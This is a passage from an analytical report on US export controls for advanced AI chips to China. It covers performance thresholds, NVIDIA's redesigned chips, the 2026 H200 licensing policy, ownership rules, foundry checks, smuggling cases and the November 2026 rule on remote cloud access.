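In April 2025 the government closed this gap with a letter to NVIDIA rather than a new formula. The letter required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. NVIDIA took a $5.5 billion charge, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The government cleared the H20 for sale again a few months later.

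### How much worse the redesigned chips are

NVIDIA found a way around each rule within months, but defenders of the thresholds can argue that a rule still succeeds if the chip that gets through is worse. A Chinese developer who has to buy, house and power more chips can train less with the same money, even if NVIDIA never loses a sale. The strength of this argument depends on how much worse the chip is, and for which tasks.

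The loss seems to have been small for the H800. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, with about 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula for training compute. Each chip averaged about 343 trillion operations a second, or 35% of its 16-bit peak, not far below the 40% assumed earlier for the H100. The 35% figure somewhat overstates how fully the H800s were used, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with faster 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek also wrote special software to keep the chips busy while data crossed the slower links. The 2022 rule therefore required some extra engineering from DeepSeek but did not keep it from training a leading model.

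The H20 was much worse than the H100 for training, because NVIDIA cut its arithmetic speed to less than a sixth of the H100's. At 40% utilisation, performing 10²⁵ operations in 60 days takes about 4,900 H100s or 32,600 H20s. The H20s would draw about 13 megawatts, compared with 3.4 for the H100s, excluding cooling and networking. This estimate understates the H20's disadvantage, because synchronising more chips usually wastes more time.

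Whether an H20 or an H100 runs a model faster depends on how many people use it at once. To produce a token, the chip has to read all the active parameters from memory. For a model with 70 billion parameters, all active and stored in one byte each, this takes 17.5 milliseconds on an H20 and 20.9 on an H100, which has slower memory. The arithmetic for one token takes less than half a millisecond on either chip, so the H20 can serve a single user about 57 tokens a second and the H100 about 48.

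One reading of the parameters can serve many users at once, however, and each additional request requires more arithmetic. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous requests, the H100 at about 295. At those limits the H100 produces nearly seven times as many tokens a second. In practice its advantage would be smaller, because each request also takes up memory and the H100 has less of it (80 gigabytes, against the H20's 96). These figures are ceilings calculated from specifications, not measured, but they show that a chip can be much worse for training and still good for running models.

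Fast token generation matters more now than it did in 2023 because developers use more reinforcement learning, where it speeds up the model's practice attempts. The argument that the redesigned chip was a success is therefore strongest for pre-training on the H20 and weak for the H800.

### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, kept the existing thresholds but changed how the agency reviews licence applications. Previously the agency presumed it would refuse a licence to send a chip like the H200 to China. It now reviews such applications case by case, provided the chip's TPP is below 21,000, its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter meets a list of conditions.

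The H200 and AMD's MI325X are within both limits. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. NVIDIA's newer B200, at about 36,000 and 8,000, exceeds both limits. The limits are so close to the MI325X's values that the agency probably based them on products already on the market rather than on a particular dangerous use. They are also much looser than the earlier rules, since the TPP limit of 21,000 is more than four times the TPP that triggers the licence requirement.

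The volume condition limits exports of a product to China and Macau to half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States for use there, from the product's launch to the date of the application. The limit is expressed in shipments in the rule's introduction and in aggregate TPP in its binding text, but it is the same for identical chips. An exporter that had shipped a million H200s to U.S. customers for use in the United States could send up to 500,000 to China.

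This cap somewhat reduces the incentive to keep redesigning chips to fit under the threshold. A company could design a chip for China with a TPP of 20,999, but because sales to China are capped at half of US sales, it couldn't sell any there without first selling some in the United States. According to the rule's summary, the policy also covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the agency published the rule. But the cap is proportional to American purchases, so it doesn't stop China from acquiring enough chips for a very large training run if American customers have bought twice as many.

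The exporter must also show that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect speed and memory capacity. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the deal. It may test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. Testing prevents an exporter from passing off a faster chip as an H200, but it doesn't show what the buyer will use the chip for.

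The policy covers only exports from the United States, so H200s made in Taiwan have to pass through the US on their way to China. The government collects a 25% tariff on them when they arrive in the US. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the policy, arguing that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

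### What NVIDIA has shipped

In February 2026 NVIDIA had a licence to export a small number of H200s but had earned nothing from it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. In March its chief executive said that Chinese orders had arrived and that production was restarting. By May, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, the US government had cleared ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 chips, apparently per firm. NVIDIA had delivered none, because the buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government.

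In the quarter that ended on 25 October, NVIDIA sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. The company did not say how much of this came from the H200. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the shipments had stopped but gave no reason (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

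About 600,000 H200s were then sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H200s could reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days.

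Beijing's import policy thus seems to have limited deliveries more than Washington's conditions did. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused the chips even before NVIDIA stopped sending them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). This counts against the argument that sales keep China dependent on American hardware. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had already predicted that the sales would ease Chinese developers' shortage of computing power in the short term but would not change China's drive to make its own chips.

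### What the number leaves out

TPP describes one chip, while a developer's computing power depends on how many chips it has. The export rules also include a threshold for whole systems. They require a licence for many items meant for a "supercomputer" in China, defined as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or twice as many 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. On NVIDIA's figures for 64-bit arithmetic, about 1,500 H100s would qualify. But AI developers mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a designer can reduce a chip's 64-bit and 32-bit performance without making it much worse for AI.

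The measure is also hard for sellers to apply. One company told the Bureau of Industry and Security that a Chinese operator could buy a machine below the limit and quietly enlarge it later with parts from another supplier. The agency answered that sellers need not collect a statement from every computer user in China but must weigh what they learn in the normal course of business. It also promised to add more supercomputer operators to its list of restricted companies.

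AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor, and a Chinese company that designs its own processor needs a supply of these stacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) placed a separate control on them from December 2024 because advanced AI models depend on their capacity and speed. The threshold is again a density, and a stack needs a licence if its bandwidth exceeds two gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its area. The control does not apply to memory already mounted on a processor, so when it began, Chinese firms could still buy the stacks as part of NVIDIA chips such as the H20, though not freely for use in their own chips.

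Performance thresholds also don't affect chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese customers, since those chips aren't exported. The American rules have therefore restricted chipmaking equipment since October 2022. Some of that equipment comes from other countries, and the 2024 rule extended American jurisdiction to more foreign machines made with American technology or containing chips that depend on it. The two kinds of control conflict to some extent, because tighter limits on the chips China may buy give its firms more reason to make their own, which makes the equipment restrictions more important. Since the first thresholds, Chinese firms have worked harder on their own processors, and Huawei's Ascend 910C has made significant progress in both training and running models, though it remains behind NVIDIA's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

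An H200 has a TPP of 15,830 whether a hospital or a weapons laboratory uses it. A reseller can pass it on to a buyer who could not have obtained a licence, and a data centre can rent it to such a customer, which is why the November 2026 rule on rented computing counts the TPP available to a customer. The January policy also covers use after the sale by requiring the exporter to describe how the buyer checks its own customers, list certain foreign users who will have remote access, and confirm that no military user will. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that these conditions are hard to audit and enforce once the chips are in China.

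## Buyers, resellers, owners and foundries in the chip trade

Many AI chips pass through several companies before anyone uses them. NVIDIA sends its designs to a foundry such as Taiwan's TSMC, which makes chips for other companies. The foundry or a separate packaging firm joins the finished silicon to its memory. A server maker builds the packaged chips into machines, which distributors and resellers sell to data centres and other buyers.

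American export law can apply each time a chip passes from one of these parties to another. It covers exports from the United States, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers, in which an item changes hands inside a foreign country. In January 2026 a European company paid $1.5 million to settle a case over its Chinese subsidiary's transfer of chipmaking items to a restricted foundry in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

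| Actor | Main rules that apply | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Performance thresholds, government approval under the foundry rule | Who ends up with chips that other firms resell |
| Foundry or packager | Presumption that an advanced chip needs a licence | Whom the designer is really working for |
| Server maker, distributor or reseller | Licence rules based on the buyer, its owners and its plans | What happens after delivery |
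| Freight forwarder or bank | Red-flag guidance, liability for knowingly helping a violation | What the chips can do |
| Data centre or other user | Licence rules if it passes the chips on or changes their use in certain ways | What its own customers do with the results |

### What a seller has to know

End-use and end-user controls depend on what a buyer will do with an item or who the buyer is, so they can require a licence for a product far below any performance threshold. The main instrument is the Entity List, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created in 1997 to deal with nuclear proliferation and later broadened. Officials can now list a company if they have reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to think it acts, or may act, against American security or foreign policy interests. A committee from several departments adds names by majority vote but must be unanimous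 to remove them.

A seller who ships to a listed company without the required licence is strictly liable, meaning that it breaks the rule even if it did not recognise the buyer. The seller's knowledge still affects the size of the penalty, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Adopts 50 Percent Rule* (2025) explains. Under other export rules, knowledge determines whether there is a violation.

Under the regulations, knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true, with no percentage specified. The regulations treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as evidence of that awareness, so a reseller who declines to ask where 500 servers are going cannot rely on ignorance.

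BIS lists "red flags" that should prompt a seller to ask questions, including a buyer with no history in computing, a freight forwarder named as the final user, and payment from a company with no visible part in the deal. A red flag is not proof by itself, but the seller has to investigate it. If doubts remain, the seller should ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence.

According to National Law Review, the November 2026 rule on chips for data centres with Chinese customers gives the exporter a red flag to resolve before shipping if a data centre will not provide enough information about its customer checks. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a harsher consequence, in which the law presumes that the exporter has the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement.

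BIS can also tell a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for certain items or customers. Exporters call this an "is informed" letter, and NVIDIA received one about the H20 in April 2025. A letter takes effect faster than a new rule and can target one specific product. But it binds only the company that receives it, and competitors may not know what it contains.

### Who owns the buyer

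For most of the Entity List's history, a listing covered a company's branches in the same country, even if they used another name, but not its legally distinct subsidiaries, unless BIS listed them too. A listed firm could set up a new company faster than BIS could publish a new entry.

BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), usually called the Affiliates Rule, replaced this approach with an ownership test. It covers any foreign company in which one or more listed parties own a combined 50% or more, directly or through other companies. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply.

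| Invented foreign buyer | Covered automatically? | What the seller must do |
|---|---|---|
| Two listed firms own 30% and 20% | Yes, because the stakes total 50% | Follow the strictest rules that apply to either owner |
| One listed firm owns 49%, and no other owner is listed | No | Treat the large minority stake as a red flag |
| A listed firm owns no shares but chooses most of the board | No | Treat the control as a red flag |
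| The company with the 30% and 20% owners holds half the shares | Yes | Follow the rules that apply to that company |
| A listed firm owns a stake of unknown size | Unclear | Establish the size, obtain a licence or find an exception |

The test does not track influence closely. In the case where a covered company owns half of the buyer, the rule covers the buyer even though the original listed firms have a combined economic share of only 25%. The rule does not automatically cover a buyer in which a listed firm owns 49% and controls the board.

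BIS chose 50% because the US Treasury has long applied the same figure to its sanctions lists, which meant many exporters already had systems for checking it. BIS also invited comments on whether the figure should be lower. A lower threshold would catch more minority stakes, but owners could then keep their stakes just below it. The red-flag duty already covers some minority stakes, and officials can still list a company by name if it falls below 50%.

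The rule applied for six weeks, from 29 September 2025 until BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) halted it on 10 November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Washington agreed to the first pause in exchange for China suspending export controls on rare-earth minerals, and the new date matches an extension of the two countries' trade truce, according to National Law Review. Exporters therefore have to follow trade negotiations to know whom the Entity List will cover.

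### Chinese parents that are on no list

A separate ownership rule for advanced chips depends on where a company is headquartered rather than on a list. Since October 2023, sellers have needed a licence to send controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The same applies if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. The rule therefore covers the Singapore subsidiary of an unlisted Chinese internet company, which would fall outside the Affiliates Rule.

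In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it was then unclear whether parts of the rule that repeated earlier guidance still applied.

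On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance on foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms. The requirement for those subsidiaries was already more than two years old, so the need for guidance suggests BIS had not been enforcing it consistently.

In November 2026 BIS said that its existing control on chips "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent had always covered more than deliveries to such a company. On its account, the control also covers chips that a Chinese company bought indirectly, or a data centre in which a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. BIS advised companies to report their own past violations, according to Holland & Knight. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past data-centre deals contestable. Companies that relied on a narrower reading will probably point to the years in which BIS did not correct it.

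### Making foundries check their customers

These rules assume that someone has already identified the chip as controlled. A foundry may be unable to do this, because it makes chips to its customer's design and may have to rely on the customer's description of what the chip can do.

The case of Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, made the problem public. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor from Huawei, which had been on the Entity List since 2019, and found silicon made by TSMC. According to press reports, the silicon came from an order placed by Sophgo. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and notified the US government. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List and issued new rules for foundries.

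BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why the agency's earlier guidance failed. In 2023, BIS told foundries to treat products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a red flag, but it found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance threshold. Contracts could forbid a foundry to examine the customer's design file, which may not reveal a chip's performance anyway. If another firm packaged the silicon, the foundry might never see the finished product.

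The new rule reversed the starting assumption. When a foundry or packager wants to export a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, BIS presumes that the chip exceeds the performance threshold and is meant for data centres. The foundry then needs a licence unless it can overcome the presumption in one of these ways:

- The designer is "approved", meaning that the US government has vetted it, or "authorised", a provisional status for designers from Taiwan and certain other countries that have no Chinese parent and agree to extra reporting.
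- The foundry packages the chip itself outside China and the other restricted countries, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company confirms the same figure.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The schedule allows for growth in ordinary chips, which the American supercomputer rule handled only through repeated amendments.

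The foundry estimates the count by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. If the process fits 90 million and the chip measures 300 mm², the estimate is 27 billion, which is below the limit. If the packager puts two such chips into one product, the total is 54 billion and the presumption stands. BIS uses the total for the finished package because a limit on each chip would miss such combinations.

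Transistor count is a proxy for performance, which is a proxy for risk, so the test will sometimes flag large chips that are poor at AI. Its advantage is that the firms doing the work can check the count. The first list of approved designers had 33 names, including NVIDIA, Apple and Tesla, and the list of approved packagers had 24, so most large customers do not need to count transistors.

For authorised designers, the foundry must complete a customer-vetting form and report to BIS every quarter. One question on the form is whether anyone seems to be overpaying. BIS put these duties on foundries because only a few can make advanced chips, while there are far more designers and packagers. This fits Goodhart's advice to put a regulatory boundary where customers cannot easily find a substitute, at least until Chinese foundries can make comparable chips in quantity.

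BIS planned that from April 2026 a designer would also have to apply for full approval to keep its provisional status, and would lose that status 180 days after applying. BIS (2026) later postponed the change to the end of the year.

The November 2026 rule also tightened the test. Previously, a chip could pass if a trusted packager reported a low transistor count, whoever designed it. BIS has now narrowed that route for designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised because Israel is not an eligible country, so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those without approval. By giving more weight to the designer's identity, the rule should make another false declaration harder, but it also burdens honest companies in countries that BIS has not made eligible.

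### How many chips get through

C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and trade and corporate data to look for restricted NVIDIA chips that had reached China. It found that between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 of these chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

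Fifty-six chips could be valuable to a research group but are too few to train a leading model. If all were H100s running at 40% utilisation, they would take about 14 years to perform 10²⁵ operations.

C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Smugglers have an incentive to keep chips out of documents. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, and it says its figures almost certainly understate the trade as a result.

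Its largest figure concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware from 2022 to 2025. That would buy about 150,000 chips at the price the universities paid, though some of the money presumably went on servers and networking. The figure measures imports, not smuggling. C4ADS found a complicated group of owners who "may have ties" to China, which is weaker evidence than a record of a shipment to Hong Kong.

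Megaspeed's ownership matters because companies in Singapore could generally buy advanced chips without a licence until November 2026. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was headquartered in China, its purchases would have needed licences since late 2023. Sending the chips on to China would have broken the rules regardless of who owned Megaspeed. If the chips stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese customers used them remotely, the case would depend largely on BIS's contested reading of "for an entity".

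According to Malaysiakini's *Jensen back as Nvidia CEO*, an American official visited a data centre run by a Megaspeed affiliate and found unopened boxes of NVIDIA chips. Officials suspected the chips were intended for China but had no conclusive evidence at the time. The article also cites reports that Megaspeed bought $4.8 billion of NVIDIA chips between June 2024 and February 2026. NVIDIA says it stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025, so either the dates are wrong or later purchases came through other sellers.

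BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, more than two years after the Commerce Department began its investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A listing requires only reasonable cause, so it does not establish that the company diverted chips. The Justice Department is still investigating, according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*.

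Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had for months delayed a listing that other agencies wanted. Although the committee can add a name by majority vote, his account suggests that the department that drafts the entry can control the timing. BIS had to name Megaspeed and six linked firms individually. If the Affiliates Rule had been in force, BIS would not have needed separate entries for any foreign subsidiary in which Megaspeed owned at least half.

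Estimates of the total trade are much less certain than these individual records. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether enforcement is working, and the estimate covers only 2024, before the H200 sales began.

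Other large figures refer to plans. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Chinese firms planned data centres in Xinjiang that could hold nearly 115,000 restricted NVIDIA chips, according to RCR Wireless' *Nvidia confident on resuming sales of H20 chip to China* (2025). NVIDIA replied that looking for chips online is different from building a data centre, and that smuggled chips are a poor basis for one because the company does not service them. This reply is more convincing for a huge training centre than for a university that wants a few dozen chips.

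Legal sales may now matter more than smuggling. Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* cites licensing data from a congressional committee showing that the government approved nearly 900,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. That is more than six times the median smuggling estimate for 2024. Many of the chips have not reached users because China has been reluctant to admit them.

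### What the prosecutions add

Criminal cases give more detail about intermediaries, but much of it is alleged. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a network that it says exported or tried to export at least $160 million of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. Prosecutors say the defendants used stand-in buyers and misdescribed the goods. One defendant, who received more than $50 million in transfers originating in China, had already pleaded guilty. The accusations against two others, who ran technology companies in Virginia and New York, were unproven when Morrison Foerster described the case in early 2026.

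In a separate case, prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with using a Californian company, ALX Solutions, to send chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. They allege that the business ran from October 2022 to July 2025. The founders set up the company 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips. According to the complaint, shipping papers named forwarders as the final users, and companies that were not receiving the goods paid for them.

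If the allegations are true, the forwarders could have noticed the first problem and the banks the second, even though neither could have calculated a chip's performance. This is a good reason to give intermediaries red flags suited to what they handle. The case also shows that action on such signs can be slow, since the alleged exports continued for almost three years and the company failed a BIS check in Singapore during that time.

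### Costs, lost sales and shell companies

Ownership rules take a lot of work to follow. Under the Affiliates Rule, the government's public screening list would no longer include every restricted company, so exporters of any controlled product, not just chips, would have to find out who owns their foreign customers. BIS estimates that the changes to its Entity List and military lists would lead to about 205 extra licence applications a year. That figure leaves out most of the work, because exporters must also research many customers whose orders turn out not to need a licence.

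BIS replies that exporters already do this research for Treasury sanctions and can buy ownership data from commercial suppliers. That is a fair reply for large companies with sanctions departments, but a weaker one for small resellers, and weaker still where a private company's ownership is not on any public record. Strict liability makes the problem worse, because a reseller can search carefully, miss an owner and still be liable. BIS softens this by considering the reseller's knowledge, and so its effort, when setting the penalty.

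Critics also point to lost business. NVIDIA recorded a $4.5 billion charge after the H20 restriction, less than the $5.5 billion mentioned earlier, and Tom's Hardware says the controls eventually led it to lose its entire share of the Chinese market. But those losses came from limits on what NVIDIA could sell to China, so they are little evidence of what it costs to check resellers elsewhere. A sale that fails because the reseller cannot identify the real buyer may be one the rules are meant to prevent.

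The new licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are easier to criticise because they use the buyer's country as a proxy for the risk of diversion and will cover many honest buyers. BIS imposed them because of diversion risks but exempted buyers with an American headquarters or parent. A Malaysian hospital group with no connection to China would therefore need a licence for a machine that an American company's Malaysian subsidiary could buy without one.

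The objection about shell companies is harder to answer, because a list of names always lags behind new registrations and an ownership test works only if the seller can discover the owners. The Affiliates Rule's new red flag applies when a seller knows that a listed firm has a stake but cannot establish its size, so it does not cover owners the seller doesn't know about. More paperwork at the time of sale may therefore bring diminishing returns, and C4ADS recommends meaningful checks on users after the sale.

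Location verification would automate part of that check. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require controlled chips to have some means of confirming where they are. In one proposed method, a trusted server sends the chip a request, the chip returns a reply that only it could have signed, and the server measures the delay. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

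maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If a server in Singapore receives a reply in four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, which is consistent with a licensed data centre in Kuala Lumpur and rules out mainland China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because congestion can delay a signal from a chip that has not moved. The method also works only if the chip's signing key is secure and the chip is switched on and connected, so a missing reply would be a reason for an inspection but not proof of smuggling.

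Such a system would work regardless of who owns the reseller, and it could reveal a diversion even if every document concealed it. It would be most useful for new chips, since older ones may lack the necessary features. Foreign customers may also distrust hardware that sends data to an American company or government, which would add to the lost sales. And a chip that stays in its licensed data centre will pass the test even if a Chinese company is using it remotely from Shanghai.

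## Cloud providers and data-centre operators

A company in Shanghai can rent time on a chip in Malaysia from a cloud provider or data-centre operator. The company sends its data and programs to the chip over the internet and gets the results back the same way, so no chip enters China.

In January 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it repeated the advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned, in a passage WilmerHale quotes, that the provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. This gap in the rules mattered much more after October 2022, when the first performance thresholds stopped Chinese firms from buying the best AI chips.

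Renting chips is a good substitute for owning them for most purposes. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, accepts that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, need chips to be physically present, but rented chips are enough to train leading models or analyse intelligence. Tan cites press reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, also Blackwell chips. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia.

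### Proposals before the rule

In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require computing providers to run a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme like the ones banks use. Providers would verify the identity of their largest customers, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The duty would start at a compute threshold that officials would adjust as the largest training runs grew, so it would not affect most customers. Egan and Heim also thought that rented computing was easier to control than chips, because a provider can limit a customer's use or cut the customer off at any time, whereas a seller loses control of a chip on delivery. On this view, a government might prefer that a doubtful customer rent computing rather than buy chips, provided someone checks on that customer.

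The Commerce Department proposed something similar in January 2024. American cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The government would have learned who was renting, but the rule would not have limited how much a Chinese company could rent or covered a Malaysian-owned data centre full of NVIDIA chips. The department had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the training reports.

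That same month the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The rule exempted orders of up to 26.9 million in total processing performance (TPP) per customer per year, or roughly 1,700 advanced chips by the White House's estimate, according to National Law Review (2026). It also created a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. This would have restricted rentals indirectly, because giving a Chinese customer the weights of a model trained on rented chips could have required a licence.

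BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. According to National Law Review, the rescission removed the country tiers, the exemption for small orders, the control on model weights and a scheme for pre-approved data centres. BIS kept its claim to jurisdiction over many advanced chips made abroad, wherever they are. It also kept the older controls based on country or use, so the rescission did not generally deregulate the chip trade, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out.

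Congress has instead considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would redefine exports to include remote access to controlled chips. The House of Representatives passed a version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version in mid-January 2026 by what Li, in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, calls an overwhelming majority. The bill would let BIS require licences for cloud services, including those run from inside the United States, and penalise companies that ignored the requirement, but it would not itself ban any rental. It had not become law when BIS acted.

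### What the November 2026 rule requires

The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale reads this unusual statement as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The rule's main trigger is knowledge that controlled chips are bound for a foreign data centre that gives covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

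In a hypothetical sale, a distributor in Taiwan wants to sell 2,000 B200s to a data-centre operator in Japan. The distributor must ask what checks the operator runs on its own customers, including who owns or controls them. The operator replies that 400 of the chips will be rented to a start-up registered in Singapore whose ultimate parent is in Beijing. At 36,000 TPP each, those 400 chips total 14,400,000 TPP, so the distributor needs a licence.

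If the operator refuses to answer or cannot, the distributor is in the same position as if it had received a bad answer. Under the rule, the missing answer is "a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'", unless the distributor resolves it before shipping. Some law firms describe this as a red flag and others as a presumption because it is both.

If the start-up has no Chinese parent but uses the chips to train a model for a company in Beijing, the distributor may still need a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule covers customers that train or provide models for companies in the restricted countries. The operator would have to know what its customer does for other companies, which is much harder to find out than who owns the customer.

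The start-up might also become a customer a year after the chips are sold. BIS treats the switch to a covered customer as an in-country transfer, so the operator would need authorisation before granting access above the threshold. This applies even if the operator played no part in importing the chips, and American companies running data centres abroad are not exempt. An operator also cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the 400 chips between two of its sites if the sites are "linked", which means networked, even if only digitally, to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole.

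The checks are broader than the licence requirement. A Singapore firm in which a Chinese investor owns 30% does not have a Chinese ultimate parent, but the operator is still supposed to discover the stake. According to National Law Review, BIS wanted to stop companies from escaping the rules through restructurings and spin-offs. Jones Day describes the licence requirement itself as covering customers that Chinese individuals or companies own or control. The other firms' accounts limit it to customers with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, and the difference could decide whether a licence is needed in many cases.

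An exemption lets a data centre supply any amount of computing to a covered company solely for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop or videos on a social network, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting, and it may not generate new content. The exemption protects a large and fairly harmless business, but the same chips can also train a language model. Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, so they would have to start monitoring or rely on the customer's word.

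Data centres already serving covered companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity under contracts of five to seven years, so an operator refused a licence could be left with installed chips and no tenant.

BIS will review applications case by case. It has reviewed sales of the H200 to China the same way since January 2026, but it still presumes it will deny sales of the faster B200 to Chinese companies. A Chinese company may therefore find it easier to get approval to rent B200s in Japan than to buy them. That makes sense if officials share Egan and Heim's view that a provider can cut off a customer's access.

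### From aggregate TPP to training runs

BIS did not convert its threshold into numbers of chips. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or 334 B200s exceed it, as do 574 of AMD's MI325X chips or five of NVIDIA's 72-chip GB200 racks. That much computing power is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy each year without a licence. In May 2025 BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, whereas 758 H100s, at about 700 watts each, draw roughly half a megawatt before cooling and networking.

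Because TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of its numbers, dividing by the bit length gives the speed back. For aggregate TPP *A*, bit length *b*, utilisation *u* and a running time of *t* seconds, the training compute is:

*C* = (*A* / *b*) × 10¹² × *u* × *t*

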